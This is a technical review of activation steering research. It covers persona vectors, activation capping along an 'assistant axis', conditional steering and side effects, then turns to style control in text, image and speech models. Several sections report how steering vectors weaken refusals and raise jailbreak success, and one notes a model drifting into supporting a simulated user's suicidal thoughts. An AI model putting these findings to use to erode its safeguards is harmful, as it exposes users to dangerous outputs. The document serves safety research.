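In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues, some of them at Anthropic, introduced persona vectors for traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users uncritically. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a plain-language description of the trait. A model generates answers with and without the trait, and the vector is the difference between the average activations for the two sets of answers. The method is therefore a mean shift with automatically generated examples. Developers can also monitor a model for the trait by measuring how far its activations lie along the vector.

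A developer can suppress a trait by subtracting its vector while the model generates text. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) did this for sycophancy and hallucination on three instruction-tuned models in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. Both traits fell below 6%, and the text generally stayed coherent, but suppressing hallucination on Llama-3.1-8B at the highest strength reduced coherence to 40%.

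Preventative steering instead adds the vector during fine-tuning, pushing the model towards the unwanted trait. Suppose the training data would move a model's activations 10 units towards sycophancy. Without steering, changes to the weights have to produce the whole shift. If the developer adds a vector worth 6 units during training, the weight changes only have to produce the remaining 4. Once the developer removes the vector, the model is less sycophantic than it would have been without steering. This method gives up one of steering's advantages, because developers can't undo the result by setting the steering strength to zero.

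Chen and Arditi recommended preventative steering because it preserved MMLU accuracy. Tang and colleagues confirmed this, finding that accuracy varied by at most 2.1 points as they changed the steering strength. But they found much larger changes in how often the models complied with harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark. The table shows their results for models fine-tuned on data that taught them to hallucinate.

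| | Hallucination at strength 3 | Harmful compliance without steering | Harmful compliance at strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

The vector changed refusal far more than it changed hallucination. This side effect was welcome, but it may have largely repaired damage from the fine-tuning data, since the same Llama model complied with only 8% of harmful requests before any steering when it was trained on sycophantic answers instead. On Llama, harmful compliance fell to 14.5% at a strength of 2.25, then rose again as steering got stronger.

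The sycophancy vector's effect on safety depended on the benchmark. On Qwen2.5-14B, harmful compliance stayed at 48% on HarmBench, fell from 67% to 61% on StrongREJECT, and rose from 42% to 59% on XSTest. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Still, a developer who used only one of these benchmarks could have reached the wrong conclusion about the vector.

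### The assistant axis

A chatbot can also lose its usual character during a conversation. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in the activations that tracks this. They asked three open-weight models 240 questions while instructing them to play one of 275 roles, such as a pirate or a consultant. This direction, the axis, is the model's average activation when it answers normally minus its average when it plays the roles.

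Requests for code or practical advice kept the models near the assistant end of the axis. They moved away from it when users shared painful feelings or pressed the model to describe its inner experience. In one test conversation, Llama 3.3 70B drifted so far that it supported a simulated user's suicidal thoughts.

To prevent such drift, Lu and colleagues used a method they call activation capping:

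h′ = h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length one, and τ is a minimum for the activations' component along v, despite the method's name. If v is (1, 0) and τ is 5, the activations (3, 4) become (5, 4), while (7, 4) stay the same. Unlike adding a fixed vector, this method changes the activations only when they aren't far enough towards the assistant end.

Lu and colleagues capped activations in 8 of 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of 80 layers in Llama 3.3 70B. They then tested the models on 1,100 jailbreak prompts with instructions to adopt a harmful persona. Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. When they replayed the conversation with the distressed user, the capped Llama recognised the distress and suggested contact with other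 people.

These results come from the best setting found in a search over layers and thresholds, so they may be somewhat optimistic. The four capability tests also leave out creative writing. Capping could make a model worse at legitimate fiction, because requests to write in a particular author's voice were among those that moved models away from the assistant end.

The threshold came from 912,000 responses, but the axis can be found with far fewer. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, used 30 roles and 50 questions to obtain nearly the same English axis for Qwen 3 32B, with a cosine similarity of 0.964 to the original.

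They then repeated the procedure in 30 other languages. In every one, the average activation for normal answers was below the English minimum, so a cap calibrated on English would alter ordinary answers in Swahili or Spanish while leaving ordinary English answers mostly untouched. The change would be largest in languages with little text on the web, where models are already less safe. Yoo and colleagues measured only activations here, so it is unknown how much the quality of those answers would suffer.

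The direction carried over to other languages better than the threshold did. The similarity between each language's axis and the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. In a jailbreak test across nine languages, steering towards the assistant end reduced the share of clearly harmful answers from 51.1% to 22.9%. At high steering strengths, the English axis worked about as well as each language's own.

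Several of the researchers behind the assistant axis work at Anthropic, but they tested open-weight models from other companies. Their results don't show whether any developer steers a model the public uses.

### Steering only when the input calls for it

Most interventions act on every input. A vector meant to reduce toxicity therefore also changes the answer to a question about tax law, where it can only do harm. Conditional steering avoids some of this damage by first checking whether the input calls for steering.

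Lee, Padhi and colleagues introduced conditional activation steering (CAST) in 2024. As Siu and colleagues describe it, the method compares a prompt's activations h with a condition vector c and steers only if

cos(h, c) > threshold

The decision is all or nothing for the whole prompt. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* introduces a gradual version, DSAS, which sets the strength separately for each token and layer. A small classifier first estimates how closely an activation vector h resembles the unwanted examples:

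g(h) = σ(θ · h + b)

The result lies between 0 and 1, and determines how much of an existing intervention T to apply:

h′ = (1 − g(h)) · h + g(h) · T(h)

If T would raise an activation by 4, the activation rises by 0.2 for a token with g = 0.05 and by 3.6 for a token with g = 0.9.

Training the classifier requires a control set of examples that steering should leave alone. For toxicity, the researchers trained it on 32 toxic sentences and 32 harmless control sentences, and used another 32 harmless sentences as targets for the intervention itself. They averaged the activations over each sentence because nobody had labelled which words made it toxic. They also compressed each average to five numbers before training, because with thousands of activations and only 64 sentences, a classifier could separate the two sets using accidental differences.

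The table shows the share of toxic outputs on TET, the harder prompt set in the LinEAS test, followed by MMLU accuracy. For each method, the researchers chose the strength that removed the most toxicity while raising perplexity by at most 5% and lowering MMLU accuracy by at most 3%.

| | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5% / 60.8% | 18.5% / 53.1% | 29.4% / 74.2% |
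| CAST | 11.5% / 59.1% | 14.1% / 53.1% | 11.1% / 74.3% |
| CAA | 13.7% / 60.0% | 4.5% / 51.8% | 14.2% / 73.1% |
| CAA with DSAS | 8.6% / 59.8% | 3.5% / 51.8% | 9.8% / 73.0% |
| LinEAS | 9.8% / 59.2% | 6.5% / 52.0% | 15.6% / 73.6% |
| LinEAS with DSAS | 4.0% / 59.5% | 2.3% / 51.6% | 12.8% / 73.8% |

Adding DSAS reduced toxicity further in every case, at about the same MMLU accuracy, because it lets the developer steer toxic text more strongly without disturbing other text as much. DSAS did not always outperform CAST, however. CAST did little to reduce toxicity on Gemma, but on Qwen-2.5-7B it left less toxicity than LinEAS with DSAS, without lowering MMLU accuracy.

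In another experiment, bananas stood in for toxic content. Given the unrelated prompt "Once upon a time", the model wrote about programming when steered with an ungated CAA vector. With DSAS, which gates the steering, it told a story about an old man and his many children. Given a prompt about a monkey eating bananas, the gated model avoided mentioning bananas but drifted into text about numbers and files, even though its target examples were polite refusals. Choosing when to steer therefore did not ensure a sensible answer.

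Conditional steering works only as well as its condition identifies which inputs to steer. Siu and colleagues found that CAST improved the balance of benefits and side effects when steering refusal or hallucination, but not when steering against bias. The prompts about bias were too similar to ordinary instructions, so CAST often intervened when it shouldn't have. DSAS fails more mildly, because if its classifier can't tell the sets apart, g stays near 0.5 for every input and the method behaves like ordinary steering at half strength.

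### Lost accuracy

In the toxicity and truthfulness tests, steering lowered MMLU accuracy by at most a point or two, but losses can be much larger when a developer steers every layer or combines several vectors. In *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026) found that two Llama models averaged 70.7% accuracy on four knowledge and reasoning benchmarks without steering.

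| | One vector | Two vectors | Three vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant strength | 62.3% | 41.6% | 39.2% |
| Strength set by a gate | 68.1% | 63.9% | 61.2% |

Guessing would score about 31%, so two constant vectors removed most of the models' ability on these tests. Gates that set the steering strength from the current activations avoided most of the loss. Gurgurov and colleagues trained the gates together for each combination, so each gate could adjust to the other vectors. Every combination included a vector for the output language, so two safety interventions might interfere with each other more or less than the vectors tested here.

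### Refusals that nobody meant to change

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and steering it for another purpose can weaken that refusal. *Steering Externalities* (2026) examines vectors meant to make models comply more often with ordinary requests. These vectors reduced the share of harmful requests refused from 86% to 30% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from 90% to 68% in Gemma-7B, and from 90% to 83% in Llama-2-7B. A vector that made models answer in JSON, a data format, also reduced refusals, but by less.

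Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested CAA vectors for traits such as openness and sycophancy on six models. Although none of the vectors targeted refusal, they changed the share of simple jailbreak attacks that succeeded by up to 57 percentage points in one direction and 50 in the other. Without an attack, the changes were usually below 15 points.

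A trait's meaning was a poor predictor of how steering towards it affected attacks. Steering towards sycophancy generally made attacks more successful, as one might expect, but steering towards cooperation with other AI systems made them less successful. Each vector's overlap with the refusal direction, the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests, was a better predictor. In all but the smallest of the six models, this overlap explained at least 85% of the variation between vectors under one type of attack.

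A developer can therefore check a vector for this problem before using it. Removing the part of the vector that overlaps with the refusal direction also helps, but in most models this reduced unintended changes by only 15% to 25%. Li, Fastowski and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on more than one direction, or that later layers partly restore what the developer removed.

Steering can also make models refuse harmless requests. A vector that represented a political attitude but overlapped strongly with the refusal direction made Qwen models refuse many more of them. Siu and colleagues report that, in earlier work, adding the refusal direction itself made models refuse everything. Such a model would do very well on a jailbreak test, so developers also need to test harmless requests.

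### Side effects beyond refusal

Siu and colleagues measured side effects more broadly, using 18 datasets on topics such as bias, honesty and moral judgement. They summarised the unintended changes as

side effect = √( average of (score after steering − score before)² )

Squaring the changes prevents gains and losses from cancelling. If one score rises by 10 points and another falls by 10, the average change is zero, but the side effect is 10.

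Side effects on reasoning stayed below 2 points in every case. Side effects were largest on moral and political judgement and on social behaviours, such as flattering users or prolonging conversations, where they exceeded 10 points on Llama-3.1-8B and reached about 5 on the other two models. Some social behaviours got worse by as much as 76%. Steering against hallucination raised agreement with left-leaning statements by up to 28% or lowered it by up to 25%, depending on the model.

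Conditional steering didn't always help. When Siu and colleagues used it to stop Llama from contradicting information in its prompt, the model became much more biased and more likely to comply with harmful requests.

A simple filter helped more consistently. It discarded any combination of layer and strength that changed the model's next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions. Without this filter, steering was more effective against hallucination, but its side effects often more than doubled.

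Some people will cause such damage on purpose, because anyone with the access needed to strengthen a model's safeguards can also weaken them.

### Should fine-tuning remain the main safety method?

On the harder prompts in the LinEAS toxicity test, three of the four models produced toxic text far less often after reinforcement learning than with steering. Fine-tuning can also teach a model what to do in a specific situation, such as declining to name a dose and giving the number of a poison helpline, whereas a steering vector only pushes the model in a general direction. Even the DSAS paper describes steering as a method for cases with too little data to make fine-tuning the natural choice.

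Fine-tuning can have the same kinds of side effects. Siu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which fine-tuning on data unrelated to safety made models more toxic or less fair, and RLHF increased sycophancy and political bias. In the persona vector experiments, changing only the fine-tuning data moved Llama's harmful compliance from 8% to 61%. Both methods therefore need testing, and steering's side effects are only a weak reason to prefer fine-tuning.

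Steering can also reduce harmful behavior that remains after fine-tuning. Lu and colleagues capped the activations of Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, which had already been post-trained, and this removed more than half of the harmful responses. They conclude that post-training ties models only loosely to the assistant persona. But they compared each capped model only with its uncapped version, so further training against the same jailbreaks might have worked as well or better. Their result also depended on fine-tuning, because capping keeps a model close to a persona that post-training shaped.

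The developer of the chatbot that insults people in debt could use a gated intervention while collecting data for the next round of fine-tuning. The intervention would need testing on harmful and harmless requests in every language the chatbot supports, which would take much longer than estimating the vector.

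## How well does steering control style in text and images?

In several small tests, steering has worked well for applying a style and varying its strength. In text, it outperformed adapters trained separately for each user. For images, researchers have mostly compared steering methods with each other, so there is little evidence on how steering compares with preference training.

Steering suits style partly because style is a matter of degree. A drawing can look slightly or very much like a sketch, and the user can choose how much by setting the strength λ. Different users also want different styles, which a company can't train into one set of shared weights. Examples are often easy to find. Someone who wants emails in her own voice has a folder of sent messages, whereas preference training would require her to compare drafts. Mistakes also matter less than in safety applications, because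 a user who finds a picture too sketchy can lower the strength and try again.

### Writing like a particular person

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering*, tried to make Llama-2-7B-chat write like individual users. They took texts each user had written, such as news headlines, and had GPT-3.5 write a neutral version of each from the same input. To get each user's style vector, they averaged the differences in last-token activations between the paired texts, as Panickssery and colleagues do.

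One user liked headlines with a colon and the words "tips for". For an article about teenagers online, the model wrote "Set boundaries and rules for internet use" without steering and "Keeping Your Teen Safe Online: Tips and Strategies for Parents" with the steering vector.

Zhang and colleagues also trained two LoRA adapters for each user, one with SFT on the user's texts and one with DPO. For DPO, the user's text was the winner and the neutral version was the loser. DPO and steering therefore learned from the same texts, unlike in the earlier study of emotions. The table shows ROUGE-L, which measures how closely the wording matches what the user wrote, from 0 to 1.

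| | Average texts per user | No personalisation | SFT adapter | DPO adapter | Style vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 18 | 0.251 | 0.234 | 0.220 | 0.283 |
| Product reviews | 34 | 0.138 | 0.136 | 0.132 | 0.145 |
| Reddit posts | 50 | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.128 | 0.136 |
| Titles of research papers | 90 | 0.109 | 0.110 | 0.105 | 0.137 |
| Abstracts | 120 | 0.206 | 0.204 | 0.202 | 0.206 |
| News headlines | 287 | 0.040 | 0.041 | 0.040 | 0.041 |

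The vector clearly helped with tweets and paper titles, but hardly changed the scores for abstracts and headlines. It also beat putting two of the user's old texts in the prompt, although a model newer than Llama-2 would probably imitate such examples better.

The DPO adapter scored below the unpersonalised model on five of the six tasks. This is weak evidence about how preference training performs with more data, since Banerjee and colleagues found that even 230 pairs could make a model worse. Zhang and colleagues also used validation data to choose the vector's layer and strength for each task, but fixed the adapters' rank, which determines their size, at 8.

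It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the individual user's style. GPT-3.5 wrote all the neutral versions, so every vector also contains whatever distinguishes human writing from GPT-3.5's. Steering with another user's vector would show how much of the gain depends on the user's own style. ROUGE-L can't separate that style from general features of human writing, because the score rises with any overlap in wording, including overlap in content.

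The savings in storage and time are clearer. A vector takes up 0.01 megabytes, while an SFT adapter takes up 17 megabytes, about 1,700 times as much. Preparing a vector took 12 to 27 seconds per user, compared with 62 to 132 seconds for training the adapter.

This method needs the user's texts and the input behind each one. It also needs a neutral version of each text to form matched pairs, but a language model writes those versions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a single vector may blend several aspects of a person's style. Someone who writes formal emails and casual posts might need two vectors.

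### Training an adapter to find a vector

Wang, Yao and Chen (2026), in *Causal-Steer*, present a way to control style without parallel texts, which say the same thing in two styles. They train one LoRA adapter on formal texts, for example, and another on informal texts. They then run each text d through the model with and without the adapter for its style:

difference = f(model with adapter, d) − f(model, d)

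Here f is the average activation over the answer's tokens in one layer. Both activations come from the same text, so subtracting them largely cancels its content without requiring a matched second text. Wang and colleagues reverse the sign of the informal differences and keep only the eight main directions of variation. They combine the results with a geometric median, which is less sensitive to outliers than an average. During generation, they add the resulting vector to the model's activations and no longer need the adapters.

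The main test was whether steering could make explanations more complex or simpler. GPT-4.1 rated the answers to 100 questions on a scale of 1 to 10. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in which CAA refers to Panickssery and colleagues' method.

| | Complex: difficulty | Complex: accuracy | Simple: difficulty | Simple: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAA, last token | 5.37 | 8.19 | 4.18 | 7.58 |
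| CAA, average over tokens | 8.00 | 7.91 | 2.85 | 6.59 |
| Blend of two adapters | 8.36 | 7.60 | 3.47 | 7.64 |
| Causal-Steer | 8.42 | 8.59 | 2.77 | 6.85 |
| Causal-Steer, simple texts only | 8.40 | 8.56 | 2.80 | 6.76 |

Most of the improvement over ordinary CAA came from averaging activations over all tokens, which requires no adapter. However, human readers saw a larger difference between the methods than appeared in GPT-4.1's difficulty ratings. Three annotators compared answers to 50 questions. For complex answers, they chose Causal-Steer as the best in 65% of cases, averaged CAA in 23% and the blended adapters in 11%. For simple answers, the shares were 59%, 26% and 15%.

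Simplifying the explanations also made them less accurate. On Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell to 4.06 with Causal-Steer, compared with 7.26 for the blended adapters. But blending works only between the two styles the adapters learned, and the text collapsed when Wang and colleagues tried to go beyond either one. Steering could push a style further before quality declined.

These tests used parallel texts, although Causal-Steer is presented as not needing them. The formality vector came from 16,000 matched sentence pairs, and the toxicity-reduction vector from matched toxic and detoxified sentences. Causal-Steer ignores the matching, but the two sets still covered the same content, so the tests don't show how it would perform on unrelated collections.

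The version trained only on simple texts provides better evidence. Subtracting its vector made answers about as complex as the full method did, even though its training included no complex examples. Causal-Steer can therefore work with examples of one style, but it still requires training an adapter. That training is easier to justify for a style that many people will use than for one person's emails.

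### Following a storm from calm to hurricane

*Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (Wei, Cayley and colleagues, 2026) tests whether steering can follow a changing style over a long text. The project is an art installation based on Joseph Conrad's novella *Typhoon*. An artist rated each of the novella's 529 paragraphs from 0 (calm) to 12 (hurricane). The steering vector is the mean shift in activations between 74 calm and 117 stormy passages. The passages are unmatched and differ in subject as well as style, and the artist's ratings deliberately covered both.

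Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct then continued the story from its own output, with the artist's ratings as targets. A linear probe, trained to predict the ratings from activations, scored how stormy each new passage was. The rank correlation between the targets and the probe's scores was 0.36 when a prompt described the desired sea state and 0.80 with ordinary steering. It rose to 0.96 when the system generated several candidates at different steering settings and kept the one whose score was closest to the target.

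The last score is partly circular because the same probe chose the passages and measured the result, so the artist also rated a shuffled sample without the surrounding story. The correlation between his ratings and the targets was 0.88 for the method that chose among candidates and 0.29 for prompting.

The stronger control came with worse text. A judge model classified 44% of passages as degenerate with prompting, 50% without any control, 65% with ordinary steering and 58% with a choice of candidates. Degenerate passages had drifted from the story, become incoherent or slipped into the voice of an AI assistant. In runs where the model saw its last 100 passages, discarding candidates that a second probe flagged as degenerate cut such passages by a factor of two to three, but it also made the text follow the targets less closely, with a correlation of 0.79.

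### Where steering acts in an image model

A diffusion model begins with random noise and removes some of it at each step until an image remains. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, which guide the network that removes the noise. Rodríguez and colleagues apply Linear-AcT inside this denoising network. They steer all the normalisation layers in Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and the output of most residual layers in FLUX.1-schnell, which uses a transformer.

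*Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that FLUX divides an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels into 4,096 patches and represents each with 3,072 numbers. To estimate an intervention, Rodríguez and colleagues average each neuron's activations over all positions in the image, much as they average over tokens in text. They then apply the same scale and shift to that neuron at every position, so the method is better suited to changing an image's style than to placing a cat in the left corner.

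Other methods steer different parts of the network. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* applies curved maps after a single block of FLUX, the block that most affected the attributes studied in the paper. *SHIFT* (2026) changes the activations for the prompt's tokens instead of those for the image patches, and adjusts the steering strength based on how relevant the prompt is to the concept.

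### Adding watercolour and removing elephants

Rodríguez and colleagues collected activations for Linear-AcT using 2,048 image captions from the COCO dataset. A language model wrote tags for six styles, including anime, sketch and watercolour. The plain captions formed the source set, and the same captions with tags formed the target set.

Rodríguez and colleagues tested the maps on 512 other captions and used CLIP, a model that compares images with text, to detect the style. On SDXL, the share of images in the desired style rose from about 12% to about 95% at full strength. The images kept about 80% of their original similarity to the prompt. A strength of 1 worked best on both SDXL and FLUX, as it did for language models. ITI worked best at 2 on SDXL and 1 on FLUX, but they found that it exaggerated styles and distorted the content.

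A user could also get a watercolour by typing the tags, since the target activations came from tagged prompts. Steering adds control over how strong the style is. SDXL's guidance setting controls how closely the image follows the prompt, but low values tend to remove the content as well as the style.

Linear-AcT does not use the pairing between captions, but matched captions probably helped keep their subjects, such as cats and laptops, out of the map. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) also pairs plain and tagged COCO captions for FLUX. The examples in these tests are prompts rather than pictures, so the model must already associate the words with the style. An illustrator with a folder of drawings would first need a description that makes the model imitate them.

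Rodríguez and colleagues also used Linear-AcT to remove unwanted objects. Image models often draw a pink elephant when the prompt says not to include one, and SDXL's separate field for unwanted content doesn't reliably prevent this. The source set contained captions that asked for a pink elephant, a white bear or a gorilla, and the target set contained the same captions without the animal. On prompts such as "without a pink elephant", Linear-AcT removed the animals more effectively than ITI, which needed such a strong intervention that the rest of the content disappeared too. The source captions must name the object, so the developer has to know in advance what to remove.

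### Styles from 32 prompts

LinEAS needs far fewer prompts than the original test of Linear-AcT used. Rodríguez and colleagues trained LinEAS with 32 source and 32 target prompts for each of five styles, using DMD2, a model that generates an image in a single step. They gave Linear-AcT the same number, 1/64 as many as in its original test.

LinEAS and Linear-AcT had similar automatic scores. The average CLIP similarity between the images and the style prompt was 0.30 for LinEAS and 0.29 for Linear-AcT, and both methods kept the images about equally close to the unsteered ones. But people preferred the LinEAS images. Ten participants made 1,000 judgements comparing images from LinEAS, Linear-AcT and ITI across 100 combinations of prompt and style, each time choosing the image that best combined the two while staying faithful to the original. They chose the LinEAS image 63.3% of the time, and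 images from the other two methods 24.4% and 12.4% of the time.

With three options, random choices would give each method about 33%, so the preference is clear. But the 1,000 judgements came from only ten people, and each person's answers probably reflect a consistent taste. The study also didn't include images made by prompting for the style or by fine-tuning, so it shows only that participants preferred LinEAS to two other steering methods.

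*SteeringDiffusion* (2026) compares steering with LoRA adapters. It trains a small module that changes activations and lets the user set the style's strength with a single number. Raising this number steadily strengthened each of four artistic styles, while LoRA's results collapsed at high strengths. The paper evaluates its own method, so an independent test would be valuable.

### Emotion and accent in speech

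Researchers have begun to steer text-to-speech models. *EmoSteer-TTS* (2025) derives vectors from pairs of neutral and emotional recordings and adds them to a frozen model's activations. It reports good control of emotion in automatic and listening tests. *EmoShift* (2026) instead trains a vector for each emotion. *Activation Steering for Accent-Neutralized Zero-Shot Text-To-Speech* (2026) subtracts activations for accented speech from those for neutral speech and adds the difference in one layer. It aims to reduce the accent while keeping the speaker's timbre, the quality that makes a voice recognisable.

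### Preference training and the average taste

Preference training for images usually has a different aim from style control. Diffusion-DPO, which *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes as an extension of DPO, trains an image model to favour pictures people chose. Diffusion models can't easily compute the probability of a finished image, so Diffusion-DPO compares how well the model removes noise from the preferred and rejected images.

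The preference pairs often come from *Pick-a-Pic* (2023), a dataset collected through a web application where users type prompts and choose between two generated images. The first version contained over 500,000 examples. The second has 851,293 pairs for 58,960 prompts, according to *FestDPO* (2026).

*Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) adapts KTO to images, so training requires only a yes or no for each picture. Human judges preferred the resulting images to those of the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 75% of comparisons, and to those of Diffusion-DPO in 69%. These results concern general appeal and faithfulness to the prompt. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026) says that models trained on pooled preferences "optimize for the crowd, not the individual". For example, if one user prefers watercolours and another prefers photographs,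 training on both sets of choices won't give either of them a personal style.

Preference training can also fit individual tastes if the data record who made each choice. *Personalized Image Editing in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collaborative Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) adapts DPO to each user's likes and dislikes. For a user who likes unicorns and rainbows, it edits images of helmets and guitars to match that taste. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) learns a separate reward for each of the 631 Pick-a-Pic users with the most comparisons. It relies on people who have already made many choices, since it sets aside 50 pairs per user just for testing.

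Such a history can capture tastes that a user couldn't put into words, whereas Linear-AcT and LinEAS need prompts that describe the style. A developer who wants watercolours could also use DPO to train a model on pairs in which the watercolour is always the preferred image. The image tests of Linear-AcT and LinEAS did not include a model trained this way, so it is unclear which approach would produce better watercolours.
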